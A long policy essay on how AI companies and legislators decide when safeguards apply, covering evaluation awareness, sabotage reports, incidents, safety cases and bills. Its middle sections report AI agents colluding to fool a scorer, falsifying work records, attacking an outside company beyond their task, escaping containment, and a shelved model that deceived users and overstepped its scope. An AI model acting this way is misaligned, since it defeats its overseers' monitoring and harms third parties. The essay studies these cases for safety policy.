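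Needham and colleagues tested how well models can tell evaluations from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, a mixture of tests and real use, and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Both were better at spotting tests in transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than in transcripts of a chat.

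Those models had been asked whether they were being tested, but Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model raised the possibility unprompted in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have suspected a test in more of them, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was testing their alignment, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of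 the improvement. A developer that allowed covert actions in at most 1 percent of tests would have passed both models without knowing how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

In early 2026, Apollo Research stopped an assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often said it was being tested. Apollo had found no flagrant misalignment, but it thought it could learn little without much more work.

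In an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, agents knew they were being scored and worked together to fool the scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents took part in a shared discussion, much of it about ways to cheat. Many wrongly believed that an automated judge would read the record of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify it. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. A rule that treats test awareness only as a reason to distrust good scores would not cover cases like this, where agents misbehaved even though they knew they were being tested.

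### Ability, reliance and access

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability trigger to its framework, with two levels of "instrumental reasoning." A model reaches the lower level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the higher level if the company cannot rule this out even when monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. The company planned to use automated monitoring of that reasoning as the safeguard for the lower level. It had no settled safeguard for the higher level and called for more research.

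Testers can try to measure these levels. Google DeepMind researchers published five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness in 2025, and found no concerning level of either in the models of the time. But a model needs much the same skills to reach the threshold as to hide that it has reached it. A low score is therefore good evidence about a weak model but becomes less reliable as models get stronger. If abilities grow gradually, testers should see a model become fairly good at evading oversight before it can conceal that ability. That supports the earlier, lighter trigger the company introduced in April 2026, though a large jump in ability between two models would undermine the argument.

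Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings that depends on both a system's abilities and how it is used. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals by themselves and deceive people about it. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The policy considers this most likely, for now, inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety, though governments may also become a relevant setting later.

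Under this definition, a company can cross the threshold without changing the model, by giving it more permissions or checking less of its work, and can stay below the threshold by doing neither. Anthropic's trigger covers both S and P in the formula, so it tracks the actual danger more closely than Google DeepMind's levels do. It is harder to apply, however, because no number defines heavy reliance or extensive access, and both increase gradually as staff find the model useful. For example, a research team could stop reading most of the code its agents write without anyone announcing the change.

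Anthropic recommends that any developer past this point make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can be short and rest on what the models cannot do. Later it will probably also need code review, monitoring, restrictions on internal access, and evidence about the models' propensity for sabotage. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but will not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic also says that once AI does much of a company's research, analysts should consider whether models have tampered with much of the evidence.

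### A sabotage report and its reviewers

Anthropic had begun writing such arguments before it adopted this threshold. When it could no longer easily rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It explained this in February 2026, when it published the report on Claude Opus 4.6. This promise is also a capability trigger, but a modest one. It applies when a new model clearly exceeds a named older one, and it requires only a report.

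The report covers the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make later disasters more likely. Anthropic's central claims are that Opus 4.6 does not have coherent dangerous goals, and that it is probably not deceptive enough to have invalidated the evidence for this. Anthropic did not think these claims were enough on their own, so the report also examines specific ways the model could cause harm. The model might, for example, deliberately do poor safety research, plant flaws in code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company. For each of these, Anthropic considers whether the model is able and inclined to do it, and whether monitoring or review would catch it.

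The evidence includes audits of Opus 4.6's behaviour, observation of its use inside Anthropic, and tests of whether it can finish a hidden side task unnoticed. Some of the evidence was not reassuring, because Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at concealing sabotage in tests and sometimes took unauthorised steps when operating a computer. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

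METR reviewed the report in March and agreed with the rating, relying less on Anthropic's argument than on the fact that the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It also thought that undetected test awareness might have weakened the alignment results, and that the audit had missed some minor misbehaviour. Public use is a sensible basis for judging a model already on sale, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model or, earlier still, whether to let it work inside the company.

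METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a separate exercise from about the same time, was less comforting. It covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, the exercise concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The two findings are compatible, because a small rogue deployment need not make a catastrophe more likely. But a company would have had to act that spring if its trigger was a plausible rogue deployment, and not if its trigger was a catastrophic risk above "very low".

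### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

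The decision rested on propensity, and no capability threshold required it. The company lost a product that was nearly ready, which makes this the clearest case so far of a propensity trigger having a real effect. Jain's announcement did not give a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether the next one will have to meet the same standard. xAI's former limit on dishonesty, by contrast, was an exact number but allowed a great deal of lying.

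A company could require that no new model behave worse than its predecessor. This rule would keep standards from slipping between models, but it would also let later models keep whatever misbehaviour the first one had, and it would raise false alarms. If two models are equally well behaved and their scores differ only by chance, the new model would do worse on at least one of two independent tests about 75 percent of the time, and worse on both about 25 percent of the time. A company using this rule would have to specify how large a decline counts and run enough trials to distinguish it from chance.

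Shelving the model also protected customers more than it protected OpenAI. A model that oversteps its instructions may be at least as dangerous in a research cluster as in a public chat product, and cancelling its launch does not stop staff from using it. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. To achieve that, alignment results would also have to restrict what staff may do with a model internally.

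### The Hugging Face incident

The events of July 2026 provide a real case for comparing these triggers. From 7 July, OpenAI ran an evaluation of hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents based on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one tended to look for a way to cheat.

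On the evening of 8 July, some agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Within a few hours more than 50 had joined in, and over the following days about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and some risked their own scores to get information for the group. On 11 July they began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about 700 eventually took part. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. Activity fell on 12 July as many of the runs ended.

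These agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they aimed to gain power or harm anyone. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but it offers little reassurance about triggers, because a threshold designed for a scheming model with long-term goals might not have covered them.

| Trigger | When it might have fired | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from staff | Months earlier | Executives could overrule them |
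| Ability combined with access | Before 7 July | On paper, the agents were isolated |
| Alignment tests | Uncertain | Existing tests missed failures that appeared in long tasks |
| Cyber capability threshold | After the results came in | The dangerous run was itself the capability test |
| Suspicious behaviour, caught by live monitoring | Evening of 8 July | Monitoring did not cover this kind of run |
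| Harm to an outside company | 11 July | The damage had begun |

The earliest warning came from two employees, who had emailed senior executives about weak security months before. They were told that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. OpenAI had the information that an access trigger would have needed, but no rule required it to act on that information.

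An access trigger has to be based on what a determined agent can reach, which a company can find out by attacking its own systems. If OpenAI had described the runs in a form, it would have written, in good faith but falsely, that the agents could not reach each other or the internet and so had access to nothing sensitive. The trigger should also assess the agents as a group, since together they achieved things that none could have managed alone.

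Alignment tests might have helped, but there is reason for doubt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, in which staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. A persistent model has far fewer opportunities to run into obstacles and improvise in a short test than in a run of several days.

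Live monitoring would probably have been the best practical chance of catching the problem before the attack. OpenAI had focused it on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. Since August it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. This rule would have covered the July evaluation from the start, and staff could have been alerted almost three days before the attack if the detectors had flagged the messages.

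### Incidents as triggers

Several of OpenAI's strongest safeguards in 2026 followed an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work resume. It had already suspended access to the long-running model after the failures described in July. In September it paused training again because an internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). The pause also covered evaluations of its most capable models and, according to OpenAI, lasted until 1 October.

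An incident has advantages over a test result. It happened in real conditions, so nobody has to ask whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested, and it reveals weak security and careless procedures as well as the model's behaviour. It is also hard to dismiss. OpenAI's staff had warned of the danger in general terms for months, but the company changed its procedures within weeks of the attack.

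How early an incident trigger fires depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose monitoring catches one attempt in ten. If a model makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If it waits for a good opportunity and makes only one attempt, the chance is 10 percent. Incident triggers therefore work much better against clumsy, frequent misbehaviour, like that seen in July, than against a model that waits. Copies of one model may also all exploit the same blind spot, in which case monitoring could be little more likely to catch any of 20 attempts than to catch a single one.

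A company can also lower its incident count by monitoring less or by classifying events as bugs, and it has a reason to do so if each reported incident leads to a costly pause. After investigating the July attack, METR wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern had affected some of its wording and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. A rule based on incidents would need at least a fixed definition of an incident and a minimum amount of monitoring.

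Outsiders also have difficulty establishing what happened. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Their remit did not include earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Even so, they could reconstruct the course of the attack and correct some first impressions, which no one can do for an estimate of a catastrophe that has not occurred.

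### An argument before training continues

Under each of these triggers, training continues by default until something stops it. On the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines that would reverse this default. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

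Before the guidelines, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had suggested that companies write such arguments and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety cases usually address whether a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's version covers training, before the model is finished.

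According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, the documentation must cover how the company trains the model for alignment, contains it, and monitors it. Some of the requirements respond directly to the summer's problems. Staff should track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour in response, and should keep tamper-proof records of agents' work. Training stops automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered for too long.

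Someone outside the training team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw or another discovery could invalidate the argument, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that argument. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

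This trigger is easy to apply because a company can hardly miss the start of a training run. Someone still has to decide which runs count as "frontier", but either compute or a comparison with an older model would be an adequate test. The guidelines don't specify how good the argument has to be.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers this a fatal gap because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The cases will therefore be complicated and rest on unprincipled judgement, while everyone involved is under pressure to continue. Westover expects companies to carry on as before, but with a stamp of approval. Reviewers without a clear standard might also favour one company over another. His essay is mainly about schemes that block releases, which he says act too late and ignore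 the theft of research. OpenAI's guidelines apply during training, which partly addresses that complaint, but his objection about standards still applies to them.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains why safety methods from other industries may not transfer to AI. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, then argue that it is safe under stated conditions, usually when people use it as intended. This approach failed badly in July, when OpenAI's agents connected to one another across the boundaries the company had in effect drawn around each of them. An AI system, unlike a bridge, may also look for a way around the safety assessment.

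Reviewers can often agree that an argument fails without agreeing on what would make one succeed. A case for the July runs would have had to include the claim that agents could not communicate, and a security team could have tried to disprove it. The two employees' warnings would have belonged in the dissent report, where the training team would have had to answer them in writing. Standards may also develop through practice. The AI Security Institute is working with developers on methods that could later inform formal technical standards, although it does not seek to impose any. In the meantime, capability thresholds are hardly more settled, as the arguments over "hardened" targets and "many" systems showed.

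The reply holds for claims that someone can test, such as whether a barrier works or an alert reaches a person in time. It is much weaker for the claim that a model has no harmful aims it would act on if it believed nobody was watching, and for advanced models the whole argument may come to depend on that claim. A case may also go unrefuted only because nobody tried hard to refute it. The leaders who hold the vetoes have products to release, as did the executives who told two employees that the tests could not wait. Anthropic concedes in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

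Westover proposes stopgap rules for use until the science of risk assessment matures. One would bar companies from using a model for AI research until six months after making it. Anyone with the records could check the date, and nothing the model said could change it. But the rule would delay well-behaved and dangerous models alike, then allow companies to use either for AI research after six months.

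## Laws and bills: which triggers legislators chose

Legislators have mostly combined the measures that companies treat as alternatives. In the EU, California and New York, the computation used in training largely determines which models a law covers. These laws describe the danger and leave developers to write most of the thresholds that trigger safeguards. Three US federal proposals would go further by letting the government block a model, though under very different conditions.

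| Law | What brings a developer under it | What sets off a further duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general-purpose model, usually one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The model reaches one of the developer's risk tiers | The developer, supervised by the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | The model crosses a threshold in the developer's own framework, or a serious incident occurs | The developer; the state attorney general can sue |
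| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as in California | The same, with faster incident reports | The developer, overseen by a new state office; the attorney general can sue |

### Computation and revenue as filters

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses a capability test, imposing extra duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because a company could dispute that indefinitely, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof. A developer above it may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it using evidence such as benchmark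 results and the number of users.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a fixed threshold ten times higher. A developer whose model exceeds it cannot argue for an exemption, and the state cannot extend the law to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. A state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

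The gap between the two lines is wide enough to matter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU would presume that this model needs the extra safeguards, while California would not count it as a frontier model. A company's records make it easy to verify whether a model crosses either threshold. But a developer can stay under a threshold without building a much weaker model, for instance by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting the computation used to generate training data.

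Revenue has even less to do with danger. It indicates which companies can afford to comply, and a start-up with a powerful model but few customers escapes most of SB 53's duties. An early federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have exempted small companies entirely. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's basic definition of a frontier developer required gross revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify the large developers that have the most duties. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill's successor scaled duties by revenue and by spending on AI development.

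### The EU code's risk tiers

Developers covered by the Act's extra duties must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain. The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out the method. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the Code can use it to show they comply with the Act.

A signatory must define measurable risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Despite their name, the tiers are mainly capability thresholds, because they must be defined in terms of what a model can do. A company may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaves a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

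OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows this plan closely, with a step for deciding whether risk is acceptable and tiers for the same four dangers. Two of these, manipulation and loss of control, had no tracked category in the company's Preparedness Framework, which handled them in other ways. OpenAI wrote triggers for them because of the code.

For each danger, the code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This rule is useful because Anthropic left its upper safety levels largely undefined and OpenAI had no written safeguards for Critical models when it built one. A company whose model reaches the top tier has to write another. But unless the Commission objects, the company can set the new tier so high that no model will reach it for years.

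A company can follow the code's outline and still accept too much risk. METR (2025) published sample text for a company framework, drawn mainly from the code and partly from SB 53, with a section on risk tiers. METR said it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. The developer first judges whether a tier is strict enough, and the Commission can review that judgement. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

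### SB 53 and the company's own thresholds

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have caused it by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

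This definition specifies how many people would have to be hurt but not how likely that must be, so "material" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that adds up across separate incidents. If criminals used a model to run a thousand separate frauds costing $1.5 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no one fraud would come near the limit. FPF notes that the June federal draft left those words out.

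The definition triggers safeguards only indirectly, through a framework that each large developer must publish and follow. The framework must set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and describe what the developer does when a model reaches them. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but SB 53 does not let the state block a release for being too risky.

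A court applying SB 53 would therefore mostly ask whether a company did what it wrote. That is easy to establish if the company wrote that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, but much harder if it promised an overall judgement based on all the evidence. xAI's framework has contained such a promise since June 2026, six months after the law took effect. The timing may be a coincidence, but a law that enforces a company's own words gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones, and SB 53 sets few minimum requirements for how exact a threshold must be.

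Defenders of SB 53 would say that this criticism mistakes the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes it as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management while the government checks their claims. According to the report, how detailed the frameworks should be is one of the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. The approach has already spread to New York and Illinois.

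SB 53 also has an incident trigger. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. FPF observes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, while the June federal draft did not. The state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but the federal draft did not. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so whether a similar attack had to be reported would probably depend on the deception clause.

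### The ban that New York removed

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred the release of a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Critical harm meant 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A court might have had to decide how much risk was reasonable.

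Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended act largely copies SB 53. It drops the ban and instead requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own thresholds. It differs from SB 53 in requiring incident reports within 72 hours and in creating an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The act will apply from January 2027.

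The original wording would have given New York a risk trigger with real consequences, but an unclear one, because a developer could not have known in advance what probability a judge would consider unreasonable. The amended wording is easier to comply with because developers no longer have to predict this.

### What would let Washington block a model

The three main federal proposals, none of which is law, reached their current form in the past few weeks. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to news releases carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, first published in July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce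 Department to set up an evaluation system, and would let the government stop dangerous models. They add that none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | What would let the government block a model | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Licensed private organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The developer has not obtained approval to release it | Independent private organisations |
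| SAFE AI Act draft | The model seems unacceptably dangerous, or presents an emergency | Government evaluators inside the company |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk resembles California's and uses the same figure of 50 people. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding in writing that such a risk was imminent. The Secretary could act sooner on a preliminary determination. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order could last up to about 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, renewable.

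In ordinary circumstances, that bill relies on the private judgement of licensed verification organisations, which would assess the largest developers. The bill text, Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, defines an assessment as a review of whether a developer's framework and practices are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Such a review requires a judgement about what is acceptable, and Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

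The word "imminent" narrows the emergency power most. A model that could break into a power company's network tonight would qualify. A model that could help a group build a biological weapon over three years might not, even if the expected number of deaths were far higher, because the attack would still be years away when the model was released. By the time the attack was imminent, the model would already have given the group the help it needed. Courts have sometimes read the word more broadly. American pesticide law lets EPA suspend a product that poses an "imminent hazard", and in 1972 a federal appeals court held that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two of normal proceedings was enough. But a developer fighting an order would argue for the narrow reading.

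Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a release only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of serious harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reported that the harm had to be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have had 72 hours to report such a risk. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic described its proposals as sensible policies that it had advocated since June.

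Unlike the FRONTIER Act, MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could stop a release without proving danger. When the evidence is unclear, a licensing rule is more likely to delay a safe model, which harms the developer and its customers, while the FRONTIER Act is more likely to allow a dangerous one, which harms the public. To set a standard for approval, the regulator would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

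Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and models would have to meet safety standards that the government sets. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a separate emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft also has a trigger for the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. An auditor could use a company's records to check whether it had obeyed a limit on inputs such as computation. A limit on capability growth would need an agreed measure of capability, and Anthropic and METR have found it difficult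 to tell whether progress had doubled.

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Developers replace their models several times in that time, so any capability level that Congress put in the statute now would probably be obsolete before it applied. That is a good reason to let a regulator set the thresholds.

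The government already exercises some of this power informally. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers of "covered frontier models" and declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise it. An unpublished condition is a very poor trigger because, although developers may learn it in private meetings, nobody else can tell whether a model met it or whether officials applied it equally to two companies.

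### Proposals for one common trigger

Several proposals from November and December 2026 would replace the thresholds that each company writes for itself with shared ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November, calls for governments to set AI hazard levels modelled on nuclear and biosafety categories. International guidance on nuclear security puts two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium in its highest category, and inspectors can establish the category by identifying and weighing the material, but choosing a biosafety level requires judgement about the planned work. An AI hazard level would need either tests as reliable as weighing or the kind of case-by-case assessment that WHO recommends for laboratories.

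OpenAI prefers a measure of how well a model predicts text. In a post of 30 November, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety improved. At each one, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before continuing, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, then

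perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Developers can calculate perplexity repeatedly and with little compute while a model is still in training. The trigger could therefore take effect long before anyone has turned the model into an agent that could attack a network.

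As a common trigger, perplexity has some of the same weaknesses as compute. It depends on the chosen text, and a model that saw the text in training will score too well, so someone would have to keep a shared test text secret. Perplexities of models that divide text into tokens differently are not comparable without a conversion. Reinforcement learning may also make a model far better at long tasks without improving its text prediction. A low perplexity suggests that a model deserves scrutiny but does not indicate which dangers to look for. The proposal does not specify the first cutoff or what evidence would satisfy reviewers that people can monitor the model.

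Amodei's legislative principles use events more than scores as triggers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block training, internal use or release if a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". That bar is considerably lower than the one in the draft bill Anthropic had circulated weeks earlier, which required an imminent risk, although Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

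Amodei also suggests a waiting period before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve later ones. Anthropic already applies a 14-day waiting period to itself, far shorter than the six months Westover proposed. A court could easily check the dates, but people would again argue over which models have "significantly greater capabilities" unless the rule covered every new frontier model, as Anthropic's does.

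Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) would make government testing mandatory before the release of "frontier-defining" models, and tighten limits on autonomous AI research as autonomy, capability and risk increase. It also proposes that legislators authorise a series of measures in advance, beginning with requests for information, further tests and monitoring, and possibly ending with restrictions on computing power or "stronger public control". A graduated response suits uncertain evidence because officials can respond to a weak sign of danger with an extra test, which does little harm if it finds nothing. Microsoft's summary describes the measures more precisely than the evidence that would justify moving from one to the next, and developers would contest that evidence.

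Amodei, Microsoft and the SAFE draft all rely heavily on evaluations. Evaluations can support a federal gate for cyber capabilities, where the AI Security Institute can repeat a test and get consistent results. A gate that requires showing that a model is aligned would be much harder to operate, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Who should set the limit

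One argument for having public bodies set the limit is that most of the people at risk have no connection to the company. If a model helps to cause an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the company that made it, and they will have had no say in whether a one-in-a-thousand chance was worth taking. Even if a company knows more than anyone about its model, that gives it no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators set risk limits. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups similarly asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

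A company, however, needs to know beforehand what the law forbids, and a court needs some way to establish whether the company did it. A statute might, for example, forbid releasing a model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills over 50 people. If the company's experts put the chance at 1 in 50,000 and the government's experts put it at 1 in 1,000, which is a modest gap for this field, a judge would have no means of telling who was right. Training computation, revenue, a missing licence or a success rate on a fixed test would be much easier to prove.

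Judges rarely have to measure a risk themselves. When an agency makes the estimate, an American court usually asks whether the agency had the legal power to act, considered the evidence and followed its own rules. For example, a court threw out EPA's cancer finding on glyphosate because EPA had departed from its own guidelines. Courts can catch careless or biased decisions this way, but they cannot tell whether a well-argued estimate is ten times too low.

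A trigger that a court can verify may still be a bad one. Judges enforced the Delaney Clause against EPA because it clearly made no exception for negligible risks. A fixed capability score in a statute could similarly ban harmless models or, more likely at the present pace of AI development, fail to cover new dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

The argument about courts therefore supports testable conditions, but not letting companies choose them. Under SB 53, a company's own threshold can be as hard to verify as an official one, and the company can rewrite it. A limit set by public officials is not necessarily legitimate either. Officials who apply an unpublished framework are no more answerable to the people at risk than a company's safety committee is, and perhaps less answerable than a company that publishes its reasoning.

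In nuclear regulation, the NRC's safety goals guide its general rules but not its individual licensing decisions, and AI regulation could follow a similar division. A legislature or regulator could state how much risk it would accept, explain the assumptions that connect this limit to particular capabilities and safeguards, and write those capabilities and safeguards into rules that testers can apply. Companies and critics could then challenge the assumptions before money depended on a decision about a particular model. The regulator would have to revise the rules often, and it would need technical staff who are hard to hire away from the companies.

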